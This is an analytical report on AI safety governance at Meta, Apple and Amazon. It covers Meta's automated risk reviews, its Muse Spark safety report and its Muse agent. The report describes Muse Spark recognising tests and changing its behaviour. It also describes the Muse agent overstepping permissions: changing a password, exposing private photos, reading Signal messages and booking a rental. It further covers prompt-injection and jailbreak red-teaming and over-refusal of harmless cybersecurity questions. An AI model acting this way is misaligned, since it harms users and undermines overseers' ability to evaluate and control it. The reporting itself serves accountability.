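Meta began breaking up its central ethics teams before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so competition with OpenAI cannot fully explain the breakup. In September 2022, Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who helped product teams spot problems early. Meta told reporters that it remained committed to the team's aims and would find other roles for most of its members, though Fortune (2022) noted that the company didn't guarantee everyone a job.

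That August, Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which changed the subject if a user asked about religion. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later called it boring "because it was made safe". BlenderBot still made racist comments, and Meta left it up. Before a launch like this, employees had to answer questions about the risks of publicising their work, including how people might misinterpret it. Public relations staff also reviewed some projects.

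ChatGPT made this process look slow to some Meta employees. In January 2023, when Google was planning its Green Lane, The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a report that Meta employees had recently shared internal memos urging the company to speed up its approval of AI products. The report relies on one employee's description of the memos and doesn't show whether Meta acted on them.

In November 2023 Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, whose job was to keep AI products safe during development and after release. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) reported that most members moved to the generative AI product division, which Meta had created that February, and others to AI infrastructure. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reported that some had lost their jobs earlier in the year.

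Computing quoted Meta's reason as "proximity to core product development". Google gave much the same reason when it moved its own responsible AI teams five months later. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the company would continue to invest in safe AI and that the team's former members would still support that work across the company. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* took the move as a sign that Meta was neglecting safety to catch up with its rivals.

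The arguments for and against were much the same as at Google, except that Meta dispersed its team, so the members no longer shared a manager who could take an objection to the company's top executives.

### The questionnaire and the instant decision

In February 2025, according to EMARKETER, The Information reported that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches. The following month Protti told staff that Meta was "empowering product teams". On 31 May, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR. Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, and the change was already under way.

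Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, it then receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies areas of risk and lists requirements for addressing them. The team builds the product to meet those requirements and verifies before launch that it has met them.

People still review some projects by hand, for instance if the risks are new or the team wants more advice. Manual review used to be the default, but under the new process the product team decides whether to ask for it. The change mainly moves sign-off authority from the reviewers to the people who want to launch, and has little to do with testing time.

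The plan covered important changes, such as updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how users share content. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. NPR listed rivalry with OpenAI, TikTok and Snap as one motive. It was probably not the only one, because Meta told employees about the new process soon after ending its fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on hate speech.

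The European Union was a partial exception. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and user data in the EU. EU law, including the Digital Services Act, requires large platforms to protect users from harmful content. The exception suggests that outside rules can preserve a review that managers would like to simplify, although Meta did not promise in the announcement that the Irish staff would check every product manually.

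### Who decides?

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta does judge product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking and missed significant risks. He accepted that automation could improve the reviews, but thought their quality would suffer if Meta automated too much.

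A former executive feared Meta would now notice harms only after they happened. A current employee who worked close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers' job was to imagine how things could go wrong. Another former employee doubted the change would even help Meta, since outsiders examine everything the company launches and regularly find problems Meta should have taken more seriously.

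Meta first said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle new and complicated issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further in a public conversation with the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, saying, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people had written rules for recurring decisions, such as how a product should delete data, and that software now applied those rules. If a project raised an issue that the rules didn't cover, the system would send it to a person.

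Sherman also confirmed parts of NPR's report. He said the process would apply first to privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, which include the areas that had worried NPR's sources most. This is consistent with the claim about low-risk decisions, because a team can make a trivial change to a product for teenagers. But a person or a piece of software has to identify the change as trivial. If software does this from a form, it makes the most important decision in the process, even if people wrote every rule it then applies.

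Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic. She thought automated checks could cut duplicated work, as long as people also checked the system. The volume of reviews supports her view. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. If people handled only the remaining 10 percent, they would still review 180 a month, or about nine every working day.

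Meta also says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineers. This answers some of Krieger's criticism, but an engineer's manager will notice a missed launch date much sooner than a badly answered question on a form.

### How one wrong answer gets through

Suppose a team wants to give a chatbot in a messaging app a memory, so that it can start a conversation by asking about something the user mentioned the day before. This product and the questions below are invented. The questionnaire asks whether the feature is directed at minors, and the team answers no, in good faith, because the app is for everyone aged 13 and over. The questionnaire also asks whether the feature collects health information, and the team again answers no, because the chats are already on Meta's servers.

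The system files the project as a change to an existing chat feature. It attaches three requirements: users must be able to turn the memory off, the company must delete memories on request, and the chatbot must identify itself as AI. The team reports that it has met all three, which it has, and the feature launches. A 14-year-old then tells the chatbot that she has stopped eating, and the next morning it sends her a cheerful message asking how the diet is going.

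Nobody broke a rule. Meta might well have a requirement that chatbots not start conversations with teenagers about their health, but the system never attached it because two answers indicated that it didn't apply. The final check wouldn't catch the omission, because it compares the product only with the three requirements on the list. An auditor who only confirmed that the team had met those three would also pass the feature.

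Sending unfamiliar issues to people wouldn't necessarily help either, because the system first has to classify a project as unfamiliar, and this one looked like many it had already processed. Under the FTC's order, a product directed at minors or involving health information needs a written report. If Meta relied on the same two answers, nobody would write one, and the outside assessor would see the feature only as one line in a long list of routine approvals.

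A human reviewer might well have asked how many teenagers use the app, but a reviewer with nine forms to read that day might have believed the team's answers. Meta could reduce the risk by looking up users' ages in its own data instead of asking the team.

Audits might catch few of the system's mistakes. If the system decides 90 percent of 1,800 reviews a month, or 1,620, and misfiles one in a hundred, it misfiles about 16 projects a month. Auditors who redid 5 percent of the decisions, starting with the questionnaire, would on average catch fewer than one of those 16. Both the error rate and the audit rate are assumptions, because Meta has not published either. Human reviewers may have made more mistakes, but their mistakes would have varied from one reviewer to the next. A badly worded question affects every team that answers it until somebody rewrites it.

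### The chatbot rules that people approved

Less than three months after NPR's report, a scandal at Meta made it harder to argue that human review was the safe alternative. On 14 August 2025, Reuters described an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that told Meta's staff and contractors what its chatbots were allowed to say. Dawn carried the story as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to compliment a child's body, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

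The rules also permitted a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about real people as long as it added a disclaimer. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. It was more than 200 pages long and included examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, so haste is not an obvious explanation. Specialists with different backgrounds, much like the group in Meta's old privacy reviews, had apparently read these examples and approved them.

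Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been in it. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone admitted that Meta had enforced its rules on such conversations inconsistently, and said it had not revised some other passages Reuters had raised. The company declined to release the new version.

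It is unclear how the passages got through review. The reviewers may have missed a few lines in a long document, though people seem to have discussed the rule that distinguishes children under 13 from older children. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every draft, so that his subcommittee could find out who had approved the rules and how long they had applied.

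Pressure from Zuckerberg may also have influenced the rules. In 2024 he reportedly scolded managers for being too cautious about launching digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. LeCun had said the same about BlenderBot. The account of Zuckerberg's complaint comes from a news article that relied on two anonymous sources, reposted in *Today's Articles (19/8/2025)* (kermit, 2025) without naming the outlet. Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show that his complaint affected the rules.

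The case weakens the critics' argument, because replacing reviewers with software only makes things worse if the reviewers were careful. But it weakens Sherman's argument at least as much. He reassured the public that people write the rules, and people also wrote the rules in this case. A reviewer's bad judgment about one product affects only that product, while a bad rule in an automated system would apply to every launch that matched it, and each launch would count as compliant.

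### Fewer reviewers and few results

On 23 October 2025 Meta told employees in its risk organisation that it was cutting jobs there, but did not say how many, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025), citing The New York Times, put the number at over 100 and reported that most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. In a memo, Protti wrote that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process that gave more accurate and reliable results.

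The cuts were modest for a company of about 76,000 people. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* found that they also affected programme managers and shared services, where some of the work must have been routine. An undated American edition of Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* counts over 3,000 people who focus mainly on privacy, but that figure may predate the cuts.

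Meta had said that automation would free its experts for the difficult cases, but five months later it cut some reviewers' jobs because automation had reduced their work. The cuts also made the change hard to reverse, because Meta will have to hire and train people before it can go back to manual reviews if the automated system turns out to miss risks.

The fullest description so far is Protti (2026), *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, published in March. Protti wrote that AI did a first pass in most cases while experts double-checked its accuracy, and that Meta wanted manual processes to be "the fallback". The experts presumably check only a sample, since manual work would hardly be a fallback if they checked every case. The system had also started to scan product proposals and code during development. This improves on the questionnaire, because code shows what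 a feature does with people's data even when the team has described it badly.

Meta has a separate procedure for products that its rules don't yet cover, including some AI features. Senior specialists decide the important questions, and Meta turns their answers into requirements for later products. This puts the experts where they are most useful, but it also means that later products may have to follow one quick judgement about an unfamiliar chatbot for years.

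Protti claimed "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no figures for them. The most useful figures would be how often auditors overturn an instant decision, and how often the system sends a project to a human reviewer when the project's team hadn't asked for a review. Without these, the public has no good way to tell whether the reviews have become better or worse since 2025.

Later changes to products don't show whether Meta's risk review works either. In July 2026 Meta introduced alerts for parents whose children talk to its AI assistant about suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). The alerts could mean that Meta found a danger through monitoring, or that its original review should have required them.

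At least one outsider has much of the information needed to check Meta's claims about privacy. The FTC's order entitles an outside assessor to a quarterly list of every privacy decision, and forbids the assessor from relying mainly on what Meta's managers say. The order gives no outsider the same access to Meta's decisions on integrity or AI safety.

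## Meta: from Llama 4 to Muse

Meta's automated risk review mostly handles changes to its apps. The AI models behind those apps go through a separate assessment, which Meta rebuilt after the disappointing release of Llama 4 in 2025. The company also replaced many of the people who build the models, and it did not let the public download its next model, Muse.

### Llama 4 and Meta Superintelligence Labs

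Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception. Some critics accused Meta of manipulating its test results, but an executive who has since left denied this (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg was unhappy enough to consider rebuilding the team, and that month he called Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, reported that Wang followed up with a memo advising Zuckerberg to rely on a small number of very good researchers and be willing to start from scratch.

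In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and made Wang its first chief AI officer. He took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which was meant to bring together the company's AI research and products. According to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, left in November rather than report to Wang.

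Wang wanted to concentrate on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while Andrew Bosworth and Chris Cox, two of Zuckerberg's longest-serving executives, wanted products that people would use. In March 2026 Meta created an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth rather than Wang. NDTV presented this as a loss of influence for Wang. The News' *Meta builds applied AI organisation to improve model performance* described a group that would supply Wang's laboratory with tools and data, with up to 50 employees per manager. The News' description has held up better, since Wang was still running the laboratory in November.

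Meta offered some of the new researchers nine-figure pay packages in the same year it cut jobs in its risk organisation. Those cuts mostly affected people who checked products rather than models, so they don't show that Wang's laboratory was short of safety staff.

### Who judges a model's risks

When Meta released Llama 4, its policy on dangerous capabilities was two months old. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* described an assessment by internal experts, outside experts "where appropriate", and company leaders from several disciplines. That description is too general to show who could have stopped the release of Llama 4.

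Meta was more specific about how it reviewed Muse Spark, the laboratory's first model. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* names the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as the key decision-makers on whether the model crossed a risk threshold. They coordinated with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with a sign-off on their conclusions.

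Naming the decision-makers is an improvement, because people outside Meta now know whom to hold responsible. But the chief AI officer is Wang, who was also in charge of delivering the model. By his account, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, took him aside "many times" at the end of 2025 to tell him that the model had to work and that failure would be very bad for the company's finances. She was talking about quality, and nothing suggests that she asked him to overlook a risk. Still, few people at Meta had a stronger reason to want Muse Spark released. Google made a similar choice when it reorganised DeepMind a few months later.

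### What Meta tested in Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as the model behind its assistant, Meta AI. The same day it replaced its policy on dangerous capabilities with a stricter one that added a section on loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human oversight. The new policy's other two risk areas were cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Meta's staff tested a version of the model without safety training, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. They also tested the ordinary model without filters and the finished assistant with its filters on.

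The most serious result concerned chemical and biological weapons. The model scored well above Meta's human-expert baselines on practical questions about laboratory work, and Meta could not rule out that it would substantially help someone produce or use such a weapon. Meta rated it "high risk" before safeguards. It then used training and filters to make the assistant refuse such requests, and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and watch for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time. Meta kept some details of these safeguards secret to make them harder to evade.

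With these safeguards, Meta AI refused 98 percent of one set of dangerous biology questions, compared with 75 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison favours Meta because its testers used the finished assistant for Meta's score but tested the rival models through their APIs, which may lack some of the filters in the rivals' consumer apps.

The safeguards also increased refusals of harmless questions about cybersecurity. In its fast mode, Meta AI refused 30 percent of them, while the model alone refused 11 percent.

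Meta rated the risk of cyberattacks as "moderate or lower", partly because Muse Spark was not very good at hacking. It solved 65 percent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 93 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rating will not stay that low if Wang succeeds in catching up.

#### What outside testers found

Apollo Research, which also tested Gemini 3, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta's staff then found signs that this recognition had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark wrote that it might be in a test in about 20 percent of samples from public benchmarks and 2 percent from internal ones. This gap is a good argument for keeping some tests secret, but the figures count only suspicions that the model wrote down. Meta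 also conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make an evaluation look credible.

An outside red team found a handful of prompts that got past Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of these weaknesses in the assistant before launch. The security firm Gray Swan found that instructions hidden in web pages or files misled Muse Spark more easily than the other models it tested.

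Not every outside test was fully independent. Meta also used PropensityBench, which the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes as joint work by researchers at the university and Scale AI. Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, which Wang founded. These ties don't make the test a bad one, but a test by researchers with no ties to Meta would be more convincing.

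#### Compared with Llama 4

*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta posted on launch day, introduced these safety reports as something new. Llama 4 therefore had no such report, and the policy in force at its release did not yet have a section on loss of control. Meta has published more about Muse Spark, but readers still can't easily tell whether it is safer than the model it replaced, because Meta mainly compares it with models from three rivals.

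The published version of the report was also late. It is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, although Meta had referred to the report on launch day. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro took about as long. In April, Meta also announced a slower, more powerful mode called Contemplating. The mode's separate safety report appeared on 3 June, according to *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, though Meta was introducing the mode gradually.

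Meta was more confident in its launch post than in the full report. It wrote in the post that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". Meta acknowledged in the report that attackers who kept adjusting their approach over a long conversation succeeded 45 percent of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 38 percent against GPT-5.4 and 32 percent against Claude Opus 4.6.

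### From downloadable weights to a hosted service

Anyone could download Llama models, but Muse Spark runs only on computers that Meta controls, which changes what a safety review has to establish. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the release a clean break from Llama.

A company cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded, so those copies keep working even if someone finds a dangerous ability a month later. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals, and run it without the company's filters. Reviewers therefore have to work out before release what the most harmful version of the model could do, whoever is using it.

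With a hosted model, reviewers can take into account safeguards outside the model, such as filters and bans on abusive users. Meta's rating of Muse Spark depends on these safeguards. Meta's staff did not test what would happen if someone maliciously retrained the model, because they assumed that users would not have the weights. They also postponed a full assessment of the gravest biological risk, that the model could help someone develop new biological agents, until a future release makes it more relevant.

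Both decisions are reasonable for a hosted service, but they mean Meta could not rely on the April review if it later published the weights. Zuckerberg has said that the Muse family will include open models. A model that Meta considers "high risk" without safeguards would be a poor candidate for open release, since users could remove the safeguards.

Hosting a model also lets a company release it in stages. Meta gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of users after a preliminary assessment, with the safeguards against weapons switched on.

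It is easier to argue for launching a model now if the company can fix it later. A reviewer who wants another month must explain why the company can't correct the fault when it appears. Outsiders also can't inspect the model themselves, as with Bing chat. Meta warned that its results for the assistant apply only to the system around the time of launch, because the company updates it frequently.

### The delay of the Muse agent

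Meta's next big release tested this argument. Muse is a personal agent that can send emails, make purchases and book travel through a user's other apps, and it shares its name with the family of models. Zuckerberg was referring to the agent when he wrote in September 2026 that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months" for safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called it a model, but Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) correctly identified it as the agent.

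Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company had put off the release of its Muse agent in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). The agent came out in the United States on 8 September, so the delay lasted about five months at most.

The safety explanation is believable because, in tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta's April report gave further grounds for waiting. It included tests of how Muse Spark would behave as an agent, which Meta described as a baseline for the future because its assistant could not yet act through other apps.

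| Test of the April model (lower is better) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions hidden by an attacker | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Carries out harmful tasks with several steps | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Takes harmful actions in a test of misaligned behaviour | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |
| Discloses personal details in at least one wrong context | 78.3% | 5.1% | 82.9% | 24.9% |

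An agent with these weaknesses and access to someone's email would be dangerous. Meta updated the model in July, so the agent it released in September may have done better.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* reported that the agent had to meet minimum requirements for model performance, safety, security and privacy. Muse had also run on Anthropic's models early in its development, and Muse Spark, which let Meta use its own technology, was relatively weak at long tasks. Still, the case that safety caused a delay is much stronger here than it was for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

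#### Why the delay ended

In August OpenAI announced that it had temporarily slowed its work for safety reasons. PYMNTS reported this under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, but Meta was still holding back its agent at the time. It released the agent soon afterwards.

The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* describes a meeting that month between Zuckerberg, Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products. Instinct, a 14-person company, had released a similar agent that was becoming popular. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said Zuckerberg, afraid of losing Meta's competitive edge, declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of safety concerns from recent tests. In one, Muse had changed a user's password without permission.

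A Meta spokesperson denied that Instinct was the reason and pointed to the months of delay. Shah said the extra work had brought the agent up to "the minimum bar" for release. Among other protections, Meta had added a second agent that monitors what Muse plans to do and sometimes makes it ask the user first.

The two accounts agree that Meta held Muse back over safety, and differ only on why the company then released it. Zuckerberg could have believed that the agent was good enough and also wanted to beat Instinct. But if the three sources are right, he made the decision himself, and the two executives closest to the product knew of unsolved problems. Meta's report on Muse Spark describes a careful procedure for judging catastrophic risks. A changed password is far from catastrophic, so that procedure would have given nobody a clear reason to stop the launch.

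### Zuckerberg's case against slowing down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow AI development. Zuckerberg replied three days later that each laboratory already has the responsibility, and the incentive, to move only as fast as it safely can. He argued that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. He presented the Muse delay as proof that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. He said Meta already used independent evaluators and had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. He suggested that other laboratories do the same.

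The delay does support him. No law or agreement forced Meta to hold back a nearly finished product for months, and the company had a commercial reason to make sure the agent was trustworthy.

His argument about liability is weaker, because Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does. A court might not accept that, but a company that expected to pay for every mistake would be unlikely to rely on such a clause. Customers are also an unreliable check on faults they can't see, or on harm to other people. By mid-November people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, despite a series of published incidents.

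Instinct is the larger problem for Zuckerberg's view. According to the anonymous account, Meta's incentive to be early outweighed its incentive to be careful once a competitor appeared. Under a common standard that also covered Instinct, Meta could have kept testing with less fear of losing its place. But regulators often exempt very small companies, so a rule written for the big laboratories might have left Meta in the same position.

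### What happened after the launch

In launch week, employees reported faults ranging from annoying to serious. Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept getting logged out. When another employee asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it bypassed its restrictions and exposed the employee's private iCloud photos.

Later that month an outside researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into the virtual machine where Muse keeps a user's emails and files. Meta rated the flaw at the middle of five severity levels and added a clearer warning to the app, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The researcher reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which worked as it should, but Muse had already launched.

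In November Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) carried the Reuters account of an employee who used Muse for fishing forecasts and suddenly received two bank balances that weren't his. Meta said that the model had made up many of these messages and that it had already dealt with the problem. Reuters could not establish whether the data was real. Showing a user another customer's real balances would be much more serious than showing invented ones, but the user has no way to tell which has happened.

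In another complaint, an employee said that Muse had reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had never connected Signal to Muse. Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* describes how Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone through its permission to see notifications, and on an Apple laptop through tools meant for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked Muse from reading the messages.

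Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp. The testers asked Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee said she had not, but the test does show that the agent could reach them. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse uses only permissions that people explicitly grant. Apple, rather than Meta, fixed that route that week by restricting the use of those tools on its laptops.

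Because Meta hosts Muse, it can correct the agent overnight, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done. Muse gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission, and one employee reported that it had booked a non-refundable holiday rental. Reviewers have to find the faults that lead to actions like these before release, much as they do with downloadable weights.

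In October Meta launched Muse Wonder, the first model from Wang's laboratory that it considers to be at the frontier. A month later Wang published a post titled "Superintelligence is Arriving", reported in The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints, and urged the industry to leave its "default" path. This sounds closer to Amodei's position than to Zuckerberg's, although the published extracts contain no commitments from Meta. Wang is one of the two people who judge the risks of Meta's models, so he could act on some of these concerns himself.

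## Apple and Amazon: assistants that launched late

Meta held its Muse agent back for months, but Apple and Amazon kept their customers waiting much longer. Apple announced a new Siri 27 months before the public could use one, and Amazon took about a year and a half to release a new Alexa after demonstrating it. On the public record, both assistants were late mainly because they didn't work well enough, so the delays aren't evidence of more careful safety review.

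### Apple's false news summaries

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its collection of AI features, in June 2024. The main feature was a version of Siri that could search a user's messages and files, see what was on the screen and act inside apps. According to MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026), Apple planned to release this version as part of iOS 18, that year's iPhone software. Simpler features, including notification summaries, came first.

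In December 2024 this feature turned a BBC news alert into a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, but Apple left the feature on. In January another summary named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps.

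A tester could have found this fault by comparing a week of summaries with the original headlines. Apple probably knew that the summaries were sometimes wrong, since it called Apple Intelligence a beta. The worse mistake was in the scope of the review, because a bad summary of a news alert spreads a false report under the BBC's name, whereas a bad summary of a family chat about dinner does little harm. Apple could have left news apps out from the start, as it more or less did five weeks after the first complaint. It released the feature too early even though it was already about two years behind ChatGPT.

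### Why the new Siri was late

In March 2025 Apple postponed the new Siri to "the coming year" and said only that the work was taking longer than it had expected. Simon Willison, the programmer who had written about Bing's chatbot, had a hunch that the reason was security. An assistant that can read and send a user's email is an obvious target for prompt injection, because anyone can email the user a message with hidden instructions.

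Apple's own explanations for the Siri delay have all been about quality. In June 2025 the company said the update had not met its internal standards, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, gave journalists a fuller account a year later. Apple had first added tool calling, which lets an assistant use outside functions and services, to the existing Siri. Macerkopf's *Apple verwarf eine fertige Siri und begann noch einmal von vorn* (2026) reported that this version ran, but Apple didn't think it was good enough. Apple chose a second design that required far more work. Christoffel's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (2026) quoted Rockwell as saying the team "tore" Siri "to the ground" and rebuilt it.

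Apple's explanation for the Siri AI delay is a flattering one to give at a product launch, because it makes the delay sound like perfectionism. TechRadar's *Apple avslöjar varför Siri AI försenades* suggested that a company with Apple's resources should arguably have known from the start what such an assistant would need.

A much less flattering account also omits safety. PhoneArena's *Insider reveals what went down in Apple's ugly meeting* retold a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman about a meeting of Apple's senior executives in early 2025. Tim Cook, the chief executive, had largely lost confidence in his head of AI, John Giannandrea, who was present when his colleagues concluded that Apple had a leadership problem. Rockwell, who had just launched the Vision Pro headset, volunteered to fix Siri. He wanted to run all of Apple's AI and report to Cook, but Craig Federighi, the head of software,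 insisted that Rockwell report to him instead.

Giannandrea lost most of his responsibilities and left in 2026. Apple hired Amar Subramanya, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, as a second AI leader under Federighi. Federighi therefore oversees Siri, much of the AI work behind it and the software Apple releases every autumn. The arrangement resembles Google's and Meta's, though Gurman's account covers who would build Siri, not who would review it.

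Both the official and the leaked accounts attribute the delay to quality, as insiders did with Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. But quality and safety are harder to separate in an assistant than in a chatbot. If Siri sends a private message to the wrong Eric, it is a failure of both. Apple's extra year may well have made Siri safer, even if nobody asked for the delay for safety reasons.

Outsiders could not help much while they waited for the new Siri, because nobody outside Apple could try it. Security researchers had been able to examine Recall before its release.

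### Siri AI arrives, except on European iPhones

Apple finally introduced the rebuilt assistant, now called Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. It let developers test the assistant that day and promised users a beta later in the year (Apple, 2026). Apple released it to the public in English on 14 September, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, and added more languages on 26 October. By then John Ternus had succeeded Cook. In November, AppleInsider's *Siri AI chief may step down as more Apple departures are rumored* (2026) reported that Rockwell was considering leaving at least his Siri job.

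*Siri AI fehlt in der EU auch mit iOS 27.2* reported that Siri AI was still a beta in the autumn and that Apple said it was not for children under 13. Apple has expanded what the assistant can do fairly gradually. In November it gave all app developers a preview of the tools that let Siri AI order food or book a table inside their apps, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. The first of these functions will take some months to reach users, so developers have time to find out what goes wrong when Siri AI places an order.

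Apple does give privacy and security as the reason for one delay. Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple claimed that regulators wanted it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps. It warned that attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords and photos.

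Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would give other assistants the same abilities as Siri AI. It offered to introduce this over 18 months while Siri AI launched in the EU. The European Commission refused, according to Apple, the only source for these negotiations.

The fear is reasonable, since Muse later read Signal messages on devices less strict than the iPhone. But Apple also stood to gain from its proposal, which would have given Siri AI up to 18 months in Europe before its rivals had equal access. Europeans can use Siri AI on their Macs, so Apple evidently considers the assistant itself safe enough for them. It objects to other companies' assistants. Apple's stated reason in China is different, that it still has to satisfy the regulators.

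### Alexa+ and the slow demonstration

Amazon demonstrated an Alexa built on a large language model in September 2023 and promised American customers an early preview. In June 2024 Fortune interviewed more than a dozen people who had worked on Alexa. They blamed a shortage of data and computing power, and a badly organised company. Amazon replied that the former employees' information was out of date.

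In August 2024, Reuters reported that early versions of the new Alexa running on Amazon's own models sometimes took six or seven seconds to acknowledge a request. Amazon was turning to Claude, a model from Anthropic, a company in which it had invested billions of dollars. In February 2025 Amazon presented the finished assistant, Alexa+, which used both Claude and Amazon's own Nova models. It began giving customers access the following month, and everyone in the United States could use it about a year later.

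The reasons on record for the delays are therefore speed, reliability and model quality. Reliability was a harder problem for Amazon than for OpenAI, because people already depended on Alexa to wake them up and switch off the lights. The old Alexa matched most requests to fixed commands. A language model has to work out which command the user wants and issue it correctly, and good conversation doesn't make up for failing to set an alarm.

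Some customers had less privacy at the end of the delay. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that had let owners of certain Echo speakers avoid sending it their voice recordings. Amazon said that its new AI features relied on cloud processing and that few people had used the setting. Both may be true, but the change suggests that the extra year and a half did not go into privacy review.

### Amazon's laboratory and the Nova tests

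Amazon reorganised its AI groups twice in these years. In 2023 Andy Jassy, the chief executive, put Rohit Prasad, Alexa's chief scientist, in charge of a central team that would build the company's largest models. In December 2025 Jassy combined that work with chip design and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, who had spent years running Amazon's cloud infrastructure, and announced that Prasad would leave. Outsiders can learn very little about safety review from this second change.

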